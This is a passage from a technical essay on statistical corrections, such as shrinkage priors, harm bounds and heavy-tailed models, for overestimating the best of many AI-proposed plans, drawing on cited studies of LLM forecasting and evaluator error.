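Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They measured how large the errors were relative to the stated intervals on questions with known answers, then widened the other intervals to match. This works if the questions with known and unknown answers are exchangeable, so it can't help with a class of plans that has no known outcomes.

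Newer models do much better on familiar subjects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models on 1,459 results from 36 papers released after their knowledge cutoffs. For five of the models, 80% intervals contained the reported result 74.7% to 82.9% of the time. On the most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

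Forecasts for one specific intervention can be far worse. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two vaccination trials. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated that a cash payment in Sweden would change the vaccination rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The measured effect was 4.7 percentage points. These were small open models, so the strongest current models might do better.

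The test closest to AI-generated plans is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). Three models proposed and implemented changes to machine learning programs, and five models predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the 269 changes analyzed and explained 49% of the variance.

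The predictions from all five models that Bansal and colleagues tested were too large on average and need shrinking. The average actual change was 0.80 times the predicted change for Opus 5.5, and between 0.62 and 0.72 times for the other four models. Someone who has only the prediction needs this slope, which equals the explained share of variance divided by the published slope (0.49/0.61 for Opus 5.5). The published slope gives the average prediction for a given actual change. Bansal and colleagues conclude from it that all five models underestimate large changes, because an actual change of 2 standard deviations corresponds to a prediction of only about 1.2 from the best model. Good predictions should show the same pattern, since correct shrinkage also underestimates the best plans.

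Asking AI models for the same estimate repeatedly adds little information. Zou and Liu asked models for the likely coefficients in regression problems and found that the errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Treating the 20 answers as independent would make the standard error of their average about 4.5 times too small.

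They also tested priors centered on a model's answers in 18 outside problems. With 20 data points per problem, these priors clearly beat the best standard prior in six problems and did more than 5% worse in four. Estimating the prior's spread from the data, instead of using the model's stated uncertainty, cut the harm from a misleading center to about a quarter in one test, but this again requires outcome data.

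When Zou and Liu made variables unfamiliar by replacing their names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. That prior is reasonable but contains no information about the problem. When they kept the names and shuffled the descriptions instead, the prior hardly changed in 17 of 28 problems, because the model had relied on the names. A new kind of plan with a familiar name, such as "carbon capture", might therefore get the prior for ordinary carbon capture.

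### When the same model supplies the score and the prior

Suppose a model wrongly believes that an enzyme is stable at room temperature, and therefore overvalues a plan that uses the enzyme by δ. If the model scores the plan and the prior comes from elsewhere, the corrected estimate is too high by wδ. If the model also supplies a prior for this plan, the prior mean is too high by δ as well, and the total error is

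wδ + (1 − w)δ = δ.

The correction removes none of the mistake, however small w is.

The same thing can happen across a whole batch. Suppose the model gives each plan its own prior mean, which rises by a fraction r of the plan's score V without adding any new information. With a general mean of 0, the corrected estimate is [w + (1 − w)r]V. For the top-scoring plan in the running example, this is 1.77 when r is 0, 2.66 when r is one half, and 3.55 when r is 1. The plan is worth 1.77 on average in all three cases.

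A model that proposed the plans creates a similar problem even if it never scores them. It tends to propose plans that look good by its own beliefs, which favors plans that those beliefs overrate. If the analyst then asks it how good such plans usually are, its answer relies on the same beliefs.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether models favor their own ideas and found good evidence that they don't. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). But the test compares models with one another, so it would miss a mistake they all make. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so getting the prior from another company's model may not help much.

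Zou and Liu traced much of the shared error to one mistake, in which the models reported each variable's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other variables held fixed. Removing this part of the error lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78, except in a test with random coefficients, where the correlation stayed high. Rewording the prompt did not fix the answers.

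An analyst can avoid the most direct form of circularity by asking for a prior on the whole class of plans before any of them exist. This prior can still be too optimistic about the class, but it can't repeat a mistake about a particular plan.

### Deriving a prior from rival theories

A prior can also come from a model of the world. The analyst lists theories about what would happen, gives each a probability, and works out the plan's value under each. For example, the engineered fungus that an AI system proposes for eliminating malaria could have three outcomes.

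| Theory | Prior probability | Plan's value | Probability after a score of 3.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fungus spreads and keeps working | 0.1 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Mosquitoes soon become resistant | 0.6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| The fungus also kills useful insects | 0.3 | −2 | Below 0.001 |

The prior mean is 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the standard deviation is 2.2. If a reviewer whose error has σ = 1 gives the plan 3.55, the corrected estimate is 1.88. Bayes' rule gives this estimate by multiplying each theory's prior probability by the normal density of the reviewer error that the theory implies. A normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation would give 3.06, which is not close to any of the three theories' predictions.

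The result is sensitive to the score. A score of 3 gives 1.07, while a score of 4.5 gives 5.81, because the higher score shifts support from the second theory to the first. Giving each theory a range of values instead of a single one would make the change less abrupt.

The calculation also assumes that the score provides independent evidence about the theories. If the reviewer gave a high score only because they already believed the first theory, the score is an opinion about the probabilities in the table, and the analyst shouldn't treat it as a measurement. A trial with caged mosquitoes would provide independent evidence.

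#### Bounds on harm

Averaging over theories can hide a serious risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. The committee could instead use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, which can't be lower than the correct member's prediction.

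Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible theories. They rank the theories by current probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory stays in the set as data arrive. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

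Suppose the three theories about the fungus put the probability of serious harm at 1%, 5% and 90%. The average is 30%. The third theory has a prior probability of 0.3, so if it is true, a 90% guarantee requires α below 0.03. At that level all three theories stay in the set, and the bound is 90%. If the analyst had given the third theory a prior of only 0.001, the same guarantee would require α below 0.0001, which could also admit many far-fetched theories.

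Bengio and colleagues tested this check in a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 90% guarantee required α below about 0.0001. With α close to 0, the check blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as ordinary averaging. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

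An analyst can use such a bound to reject dangerous plans, but not as a corrected estimate, since it is pessimistic by design. It also fails if the true theory has a prior probability of zero. If a plan relies on a mechanism no human has thought of, the true theory won't be on the list. The analyst can add "none of the above" and give it some probability, but then has to decide what the plan is worth in that case, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

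Data may also fail to separate the theories that matter. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a variable shows whether harm occurred with the theory that it shows whether someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. It can be just as hard to distinguish a plan that would produce good results from one that would only produce good reports.

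*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system to estimate such probabilities for statements in ordinary language. The training data would record "someone claimed that X is safe" separately from "X is safe", and the system would infer whether the second statement is true. Training would never reward a prediction for its consequences, so it would give the system no incentive to get a plan approved, which would address one cause of circularity. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system but no complete design, and its theorems don't establish that the resulting probabilities would reflect the relevant hazards. It also warns that someone could manipulate the prior or the training data.

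### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior" to combine what an AI system can learn from a huge amount of data with human judgment about which explanations make sense. Beth Barnes explains the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) with an example about dog breeds. In a set of labeled photos, every husky is standing on snow. A neural network could learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", and would then misclassify huskies on grass. People would find it far more plausible that "husky" refers to the fluffy, wolf-like dog.

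The method searches for a body of knowledge, Z, such as a long set of written instructions. People judge how plausible Z is, and how likely each known answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgments, so that the search can consider far more candidates than people could read. The search looks for the Z that maximizes

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

The sum is the logarithm of the product of prior and likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, so human judgment affects the result without overriding the data. A Z that people find a hundred times less plausible than another still wins if it makes each of ten known answers twice as likely, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. People use the winning Z to answer new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

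For plans, the data would be the outcomes of everything people have tried, which is too much for anyone to read. Confident proposals might have succeeded more often only because well-funded organizations wrote them. A network could learn to treat confident language as a sign of success, while people would prefer the explanation about funding. The winning Z might include the claim that 5% of plans of a certain kind work, along with an explanation of why. People could then use Z to set m and τ for new plans, with AI systems helping them find and debate the relevant passages.

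Nobody can do this yet. Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and the main open problem is what form Z should take. A text containing everything a network knows would be extremely long and hard to search for, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Z could instead be a neural network with notes explaining its parts, but the notes might be wrong. A note could describe a snow detector as a husky detector without making the network fit the training photos any worse. Barnes hopes people would notice that the supposed husky detector ignores ears and fur.

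The search also creates its own optimizer's curse, because the total it maximizes includes a human plausibility rating that can be wrong.

### Limits on what a plan can achieve

An analyst who understands a plan's goal can sometimes cap its possible effect without understanding its method. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so at the current level no plan can prevent two million deaths a year from it. A program with 48% accuracy can't gain more than 52 percentage points.

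In the normal model, a cap c cuts off the prior above c. Without the cap, the true value given the score is normally distributed around the usual corrected estimate, A, with standard deviation s = σ√w. The cap removes the part of this distribution above c, and the mean of what remains is

A − s × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (c − A)/s.

The table gives corrected estimates for two scores with σ = 1, under a flat prior and under the prior from the running example (m = 0, τ = 1).

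| Score | Prior | No cap | Cap of 5 | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 | Flat | 3.55 | 3.40 | 2.37 |
| 3.55 | τ = 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 10 | Flat | 10.00 | 4.81 | 2.86 |
| 10 | τ = 1 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 2.79 |

A cap on how good a plan can be prevents absurd estimates but can't replace information about typical plans. With a flat prior, a cap of 3 reduces a score of 10 to 2.86, which is still nearly as high as the cap allows. A cap has much less effect on scores below it. With the same flat prior and a cap of 5, a score of 3.55 becomes 3.40, far above the 1.77 that the correct prior gives.

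A score of 10 when the cap is 3 should also make the analyst doubt σ. The score must be at least 7 too high, which is an error of seven standard deviations if σ is 1. The evaluator's errors are much more likely to be larger than the analyst assumed, in which case the other scores need more shrinkage too.

The analyst should be sure that the cap is a real limit. The number of people who have a disease limits how many a treatment can cure, but a more capable system might beat the best result anyone has achieved so far. A cap on the intended benefit also doesn't cover side effects. The fungus can't prevent more malaria deaths than would otherwise occur, but that doesn't limit how much it could damage crops that depend on insects.

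## How a wrong mean or spread distorts the result

A prior from a small pilot, a panel of experts or a language model will rarely match the true distribution of plan values exactly. When it doesn't, the corrected estimates are wrong on average. The error from a wrong spread grows with the number of plans, while the error from a wrong mean stays the same.

### The disappointment that remains

Suppose true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, but the analyst assumes m′ and τ′, which give a shrinkage weight of w′ instead of w. All plans have the same σ, so the highest-scoring plan still wins. As before, its score averages m + κ_N√(τ² + σ²) and its true value averages m + wκ_N√(τ² + σ²). The analyst corrects the score to

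w′[m + κ_N√(τ² + σ²)] + (1 − w′)m′.

Subtracting the true value gives

residual disappointment = (w′ − w) κ_N √(τ² + σ²) + (1 − w′)(m′ − m).

The first term comes from the wrong weight and the second from the wrong mean. If an analyst makes no correction, w′ = 1 and the formula gives the full optimizer's curse.

In the 100-plan example, κ_N√(τ² + σ²) is 3.55 and w is 0.5. An analyst who assumes a τ of 2 instead of 1 gets w′ = 0.8 and overestimates the winner by 0.3 × 3.55, or 1.06. With 10,000 plans, the same mistake leads to an overestimate of 1.63. An analyst who gets the spread right but sets the mean 1 too high overestimates the winner by 0.5, whether there are 100 plans or 10,000.

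If the reviewers also overrate every plan by b and nobody subtracts b, the formula gains a third term, w′b. A prior that is too wide therefore also leaves more of this shared bias in the estimate. The table shows the residual disappointment for several mistakes. A negative number means the analyst undervalues the winner.

| Assumed prior | 100 plans | 10,000 plans | 100 plans, shared bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
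| Correct (m′ = 0, τ′ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Too wide (τ′ = 2) | 1.06 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| Mean too high (m′ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Too wide and mean too high | 1.26 | 1.83 | 2.06 |
| Too narrow (τ′ = 0.5) | −1.06 | −1.63 | −0.86 |
| Mean too low (m′ = −1) | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Errors of this size are easy to make when a prior is estimated from a few outcomes. Hu and Tang, for example, took their prior for math problems from a single pilot run.

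For an analyst who is unsure about the prior, widening it and lowering its mean doesn't work well as a precaution, because the mean of a wide prior has little effect on the estimates. With τ′ = 2 and m′ = −1, the analyst still overestimates the best of 100 plans by 0.86. To remove the whole overestimate, the analyst would have to lower the mean to −5.3, or to −8.2 for 10,000 plans.

Halving σ by mistake has exactly the same effect as doubling τ, since only their ratio matters.

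### When the correction is too strong

Suppose the committee's current program is worth 1.5. With the correct prior, a plan must score above 3 for its estimated value to exceed that. The best of 100 plans scores above 3 in 82% of batches, and switching in those cases gains the committee an average of 0.30 across all batches. With τ′ = 0.5, a plan would have to score above 7.5, which happens about once in 180,000 batches. The committee would almost never switch, so it would miss the average gain of 0.30.

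A committee can discover from its winners' outcomes that its prior is too wide. With τ′ = 2, it expects its winners to average 2.84, but they average 1.77. After eight such plans with accurately measured outcomes, the average shortfall would be about four times its standard error. The committee gets no comparable warning if its prior is too narrow, because the plans it rejects produce no outcomes. It may even take the lack of failures as a sign that its skepticism is working.

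The mistake is easier to notice if some plans still pass. If the current program were worth only 0.5, the same narrow prior would let most winners through, and their estimates would average about 0.7 while their true values averaged about 1.8. So if plans regularly do better than their corrected estimates, there is reason to suspect the prior.

Even a correct prior gives poor estimates for exceptional plans. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, work out when shrinkage makes the estimate for one particular option worse. For a plan with a fixed true value, shrinkage reduces the variance of the estimate from σ² to w²σ² but adds a bias of (1 − w) times the plan's distance from the mean. The raw score has the smaller expected squared error if the plan lies more than

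√(2 + σ²/τ²)

prior standard deviations from the mean. In the running example the limit is 1.73, and about 8 plans in 100 lie beyond it, half of them unusually good. If the analyst assumes τ′ = 0.5, the limit falls to 1.22, and shrinkage worsens the estimates for about 22 plans in 100.

The same comparison shows how wrong a prior can be before it does more harm than good. Averaged over all plans, the squared error of the corrected estimates is w′²σ² + (1 − w′)²[τ² + (m′ − m)²]. This is smaller than the raw scores' σ² whenever

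τ² + (m′ − m)² < σ² + 2τ′².

With τ′ = 0.5 and the correct mean, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5, so the analyst still does better than with raw scores. The mean squared error is 0.68, compared with 1 for raw scores and 0.5 for the correct prior. If the mean is also off by more than 0.71, the raw scores are better.

So a moderately wrong prior is usually better than none for estimating a typical plan's value. It may still not be good enough for a decision about the winning plan, as the example of the committee with the narrow prior shows.

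### When a wrong prior changes the choice

When evaluation errors differ between plans, the prior can also decide which plan wins. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with σ = 1, and a novel one scores 6 with σ = 3. With a prior mean of 0, their corrected estimates are

3τ²/(τ² + 1) and 6τ²/(τ² + 9).

They are equal when τ² = 7, so the familiar plan ranks higher if τ is below about 2.65, and the novel plan ranks higher if τ is above that.

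| τ | Familiar plan | Novel plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 4.41 |

An analyst who assumes τ is 5 when it is really 1 picks the novel plan and loses 0.90 on average. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake loses 1.53. Near the crossover, an analyst who chooses wrongly loses little because the two plans are worth nearly the same.

The prior mean also matters here, because it gets more weight in the estimate for the plan with the noisier score. With a prior mean of m, the crossover is at τ² = 7 − 8m/3, so it falls to τ = 2.08 for a mean of 1 and rises to τ = 3.11 for a mean of −1. Two reviewers who agree on the scores, the errors and a τ of 2.5 can therefore choose different plans if one is a little more optimistic about plans in general.

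All of this assumes that one prior fits both plans. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found a real case where that assumption led to worse choices. The Opportunity Atlas estimates how children from low-income families in each US Census tract fare as adults. Tracts with few such children have noisier estimates, but those children also tend to do better. Ordinary shrinkage pulls the estimates for these tracts strongly toward a national mean that is too low for them. For a few of the 15 measures Chen examined, the tracts chosen by shrunk estimates were worse on average than those chosen by raw estimates.

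The problem was mild for the measure a Seattle housing program had used to recommend neighborhoods, and shrinkage still helped there. Chen's remedy lets the prior's mean and spread vary with the standard error. For the median measure, it improved on ordinary shrinkage by 3.2 times as much as ordinary shrinkage improved on raw estimates.

Novel plans may need their own prior for the same reason. Reviewers probably make larger errors on them, and their true values may also vary more. Hull and Kolesár point out that if the spread of true values rises in exact proportion to the error, every option gets the same weight. In the two-plan example, a τ of 1 for familiar plans and 3 for novel ones gives both plans a weight of 0.5, and the novel plan ranks first, at 3.0 to the familiar plan's 1.5. An analyst who applied the familiar plans' τ of 1 to both would wrongly pick the familiar plan.

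Novel plans could also be worse on average, which would favor the familiar plan. Hull and Kolesár think that in most applications the mean is more likely than the spread to vary with precision. For AI proposals either seems possible, so the analyst should at least ask for separate priors on familiar and novel plans and check whether the choice changes.

### Letting each score set its own shrinkage

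Companies that run many online experiments face a version of this problem because one prior may not fit every product. Researchers at Meta have proposed a correction that relies less on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues introduced it in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues developed it further in a 2026 paper with the same title.

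One study simulated experiments, kept only those with statistically significant gains, and compared three estimates of the true effects: the raw results, ordinary shrinkage and the study's own hybrid method. With a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage had no bias among the selected experiments, and no other method should do better. When the true mean was raised but the prior mean stayed at zero, ordinary shrinkage got steadily worse, while the raw results got better because fewer experiments passed by luck. The hybrid method did better than the raw results throughout, but ordinary shrinkage did better than the hybrid when the true mean was close to zero. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw results.

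Another of their simulations covers selection that the analyst doesn't see. A company might launch a change only if it improves both clicks and revenue, and then estimate the revenue effect alone. If the two effects are correlated, passing the test on clicks is evidence of a larger revenue effect. The prior doesn't include that evidence, so ordinary shrinkage corrected too much. The hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage but a larger mean squared error.

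Plans from an AI system could go through a similar filter. Suppose the system privately rates its plans with an error of standard deviation 1, independent of the reviewers' errors, and submits only those it rates above average. In the running example, the submitted plans are worth 0.56 on average instead of 0. An analyst whose prior describes all the system's plans would undervalue the submitted ones.

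The hybrid method replaces the prior variance τ′² with a figure that depends on the score itself:

v = [(V − m′)² + τ′²]/4,

and uses v/(v + σ²) as the shrinkage weight. A score far from the prior mean counts as evidence that the prior is too narrow for that experiment, so the method shrinks it less. If the true mean is 3 and the analyst assumes 0, with τ′ = σ = 1, a typical plan scores 3. Ordinary shrinkage values it at 1.50, while the hybrid method gives 2.14.

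The price is a much weaker correction for the winner when the prior is right. With m′ = 0, the formula lowers a score by

4σ²V/(V² + τ′² + 4σ²),

which can never be more than σ and goes to zero for very high scores. In the running example it corrects a score of 3.55 to 2.74 when the plan is worth 1.77 on average, and a score of 5.45 to 4.82 when the plan is worth 2.72. A larger batch makes this worse, because the top score is higher and the method subtracts less from it.

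Mudd and colleagues tested the hybrid on 167 experiments at Meta that had been repeated on new users or advertisers. The hybrid came closest to the repeated results, with an average absolute difference of 1.012 thousandths, compared with 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.280 for the raw results. Ordinary shrinkage had pulled the winners too far toward zero. The 90% intervals of all three methods had about the right coverage, at 91% or 92%.

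But Meta knows the standard error of each experiment fairly well, so a surprising result there is good evidence of an unusual effect. A surprising score for an unprecedented plan may only mean that the reviewer made an unusually large mistake. The hybrid formula always attributes such a score to the plan rather than to a mistake, so I would use it for AI plans only after checking against outcomes that σ is about right for high-scoring plans.

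### When a small error stays small

The examples so far involve large mistakes, such as a spread off by a factor of two. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that small mistakes do little harm under certain conditions. The paper measures the distance ε between two priors by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

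In their setting, a decision maker chooses among options H times and sees a reward after each choice. One popular rule, Thompson sampling, draws a single set of values from the current posterior and picks the option that is best in that draw. If the options' true values never differ by more than B, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

2H²εB.

One factor of H comes in because every choice can go wrong, and the other because an early wrong choice changes the data that later choices rely on. The bound extends to rules that use n draws from the posterior, with an extra factor of n. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

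The proof uses a lemma that also applies to a committee choosing one plan after one round of scoring. Averaged over the possible scores, the distance between the two posteriors is at most 2ε. If both priors confine true values to the same range of width B, the largest error in any plan's corrected estimate therefore averages at most 2εB. Picking the plan with the highest estimate then loses at most twice that on average, or 4εB. With an ε of 0.01 and a range of 10, the average loss is at most 0.4.

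The last step uses a general fact that *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) states for organizational plans. If the valuation error stays within a limit for every plan, the loss is at most twice that limit. According to the paper, an average error on past cases can't establish such a limit for plans nobody has tried.

The guarantee also requires both analysts to use the same, correct error model, so it doesn't cover a wrong σ. True values must be bounded, or at least have light tails, and the plans must come from the process that the true prior describes. Finally, ε is the distance between the priors for all the options together, which matters most for a large batch.

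### When the search finds the error

The opposite concern comes from a well-known argument about advanced AI. If the prior or the error variances are too favorable to some unusual kind of plan, the corrected estimates for those plans will be too high, and a wide search is likely to find one.

This can happen with a prior that is almost right. In a slightly modified version of the running example, the analyst correctly believes that σ is 1 and that most plans' values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the analyst also believes that one plan in 100 is a breakthrough worth 6, when none is.

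| Plan | Correct estimate | Estimate with the imagined breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 3.55 (typical best of 100) | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Score of 5.45 (typical best of 10,000) | 2.72 | 5.85 |

Averaged over all plans, the mistake raises the estimates by only about 0.004. It barely affects the best of 100 plans, but it more than doubles the estimate for the best of 10,000. Ordinary plans score 5.45 so rarely that an analyst who sees that score becomes 95% sure of having found a breakthrough. If the current program were worth 4, the committee would replace it with a plan worth 2.72.

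This is consistent with the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues. The distance between the two priors is 0.01 for a single plan. For N plans together it is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 for 100 plans and practically 1 for 10,000. At that distance the bound is larger than the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing.

Their lemma also averages over all the scores that might arrive, while the committee has to act on one particular set. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives a bound for fixed data. The distance between the posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors, where Z is the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior, on a scale where the highest possible likelihood is 1. For a single plan in the running example,

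Z = √½ × exp(−V²/4).

The factor 2/Z is 2.8 for a score of 0, 66 for 3.55 and about 4,700 for 5.45. These values are limits, not predictions, but they show how quickly the protection disappears for high scores. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) gives conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can produce any desired conclusion. Sprungk notes that such results depend heavily on how one measures the size of a change.

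#### How fast the damage can grow

Chen proves a limit on how much a search can magnify an average error. Suppose someone picks the m best of N options by imperfect corrected estimates. The average loss per chosen option, compared with using the correct prior, is at most

2√(N/m) × the root-mean-square error of the estimates.

The Seattle program chose the top third of tracts, which makes the factor about 3.5. The factor is 200 when picking one plan out of 10,000, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could in principle cause a loss of 20. Chen suspects the real losses are smaller, because accurate estimates also make wrong choices less frequent.

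Growth with √N can occur in practice and is not just a weakness of the proof. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a similar result for systems that generate N answers with a language model and pick the one a reward model rates highest. In the worst case, their loss grows roughly in proportion to √N times the reward model's average error.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to measuring the reward model's error by squared differences. Multiplying every rating by ten changes the squared error but not which answer ranks first. If error is instead measured by how often the reward model puts two answers in the wrong order, picking the top-rated answer is optimal. The objection is reasonable for someone who only needs to choose among the answers. But a committee comparing the winner with its current program also needs an accurate estimate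 of the winner's value, so the scale matters.

Bastani and colleagues give an example of a model that is accurate on average but very wrong about the option an optimizer selects with it. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and falls to zero at the maximum dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits data from random doses with a root-mean-square error of about 6. An optimizer that uses this line picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the actual benefit is zero.

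#### When more plans make the choice worse

A wrong σ can do more harm than a wrong prior because it can change which plan ranks first. Suppose all plans come from the running example, but for one plan in 100 the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. The analyst doesn't know this and uses σ = 1 for every plan.

In a batch of 10,000, about 100 plans have the larger error, and the highest score among these averages 12.8. The highest score among the other 9,900 is about 5.4, so one of the 100 almost always ranks first. The analyst values that plan at 6.4, but it is worth 0.5 on average. An analyst who knew which plans had the larger errors would have picked a plan worth about 2.7.

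In a batch of 100 with one such plan, the committee chooses that plan only about a quarter of the time, and its choice is worth about 1.4 on average. Asking for 100 times as many plans therefore lowers the average value of the committee's choice from 1.4 to 0.5. With a correct error model, the larger batch would have raised that value from 1.77 to 2.72.

The reassuring result is thus most relevant when a committee chooses among a few dozen plans, has a record for their source, and has measured the errors. The argument about wide searches applies when there are thousands of candidates, or when the proposer can search for the kinds of plans the committee overvalues. A committee can partly control which situation it is in by limiting how many plans it requests. It can also check whether σ holds for the kinds of plans that keep winning, which is more useful than making the prior slightly more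 accurate for the average plan.

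## Choosing the shape of the tails

The examples in the previous section mostly used normal distributions with different means and spreads. For a very high score, the shape of the distributions can matter more than their means or spreads. Values ten standard deviations from the center practically never occur under a normal distribution, but they occasionally occur under a heavy-tailed one. The analyst has to decide whether heavy tails describe the plans, the evaluator's errors or both.

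### One score, three answers

Suppose a plan scores 10, the prior is centered at 0, and the prior and the error both have a scale of 1. The analyst considers the normal distribution and the Cauchy distribution, whose density at this scale is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). Half of the Cauchy distribution's values lie between −1 and 1, but about 6% lie beyond ±10. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

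If the prior and the error are both normal, w is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 5.

With a Cauchy prior and a normal error, Tweedie's formula gives the corrected estimate by adding to the score σ² times the slope of the log density of the scores. For high scores, that density is close to the Cauchy density, whose logarithm has a slope of −2V/(1 + V²). At a score of 10 the slope is about −0.2, so if σ² = 1 the corrected estimate is about 9.8.

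If we swap the two distributions, so that the prior is normal and the error is Cauchy, the expected error is 9.8 and the plan's expected value is 0.2.

| Score | Normal prior, normal error | Cauchy prior, normal error | Normal prior, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.91 | 0.64 |
| 5.45 | 2.72 | 5.05 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.80 | 0.20 |

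The choice of tails hardly matters for a score of 1. For a score of 10, it moves the estimate from 0.2 to 9.8, while moving the prior's center from 0 to 1 would change the three estimates by only 0.5, 0.02 and 1.0.

A score of 10 requires an extraordinary plan, an extraordinary error, or a fairly unusual amount of both. If plan values and errors both follow standard normal distributions, a plan worth 5 with an error of 5 is e²⁵ times as likely as a plan worth 10 with no error, so the estimate lands in the middle. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, a value of 10 is only 101 times less likely than a value of 0, so if one distribution is Cauchy and the other is normal, the best explanation is a single large value from the Cauchy. The source with the heavier tail therefore accounts for most of the score, and the estimate stays near 10 if that source is the plan's value or near 0 if it is the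 error.

Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this in 1973, for a single observation far from the prior. Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1979 which error distributions lead an analyst to reject an outlier among several observations, and that normal errors never do. O'Hagan and Pericchi review fifty years of such results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), and caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

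If both distributions are Cauchy, the corrected estimate is 5 again, but the plan is probably worth either about 0 or about 10. The chance that it is worth between 3 and 7 is only 11%, so a committee that budgets for a value of 5 would very likely be off by more than 2.

The last column of the table also shows that the correction can change the ranking even when every plan has the same prior and error distribution. With a normal prior and Cauchy errors, the estimate peaks at about 0.75 for a score of 2.5 and falls at higher scores. A plan that scores 2.5 is therefore a better choice than one that scores 10.

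### Outliers among Bing's experiments

In online experiments, analysts have good reason to believe outlying results. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) fitted a Student-t distribution to the true effects of about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's Bing. The distribution's degrees of freedom set how heavy its tails are. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy distribution, and very large values approximate the normal. The estimate for Bing was between 1 and 2, which implies an infinite variance. Other researchers have reported fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

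The later guide by Azevedo and colleagues uses a prior with 1.309 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.0030. The typical standard error is 0.0224, so an ordinary idea's effect is much smaller than the noise. The first two corrected estimates below are implied by the guide's thresholds for when a change becomes worth making. The third follows from the same prior.

| Measured gain | In standard errors | Corrected, fat-tailed prior | Corrected, normal prior |
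|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

The normal prior from the earlier Bing example shrinks every result to about 40% of its observed size. The fat-tailed prior shrinks the smallest gain in the table to 19% of its observed size and the largest to 95%. The smallest gain is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is still probably luck because ordinary ideas have almost no effect.

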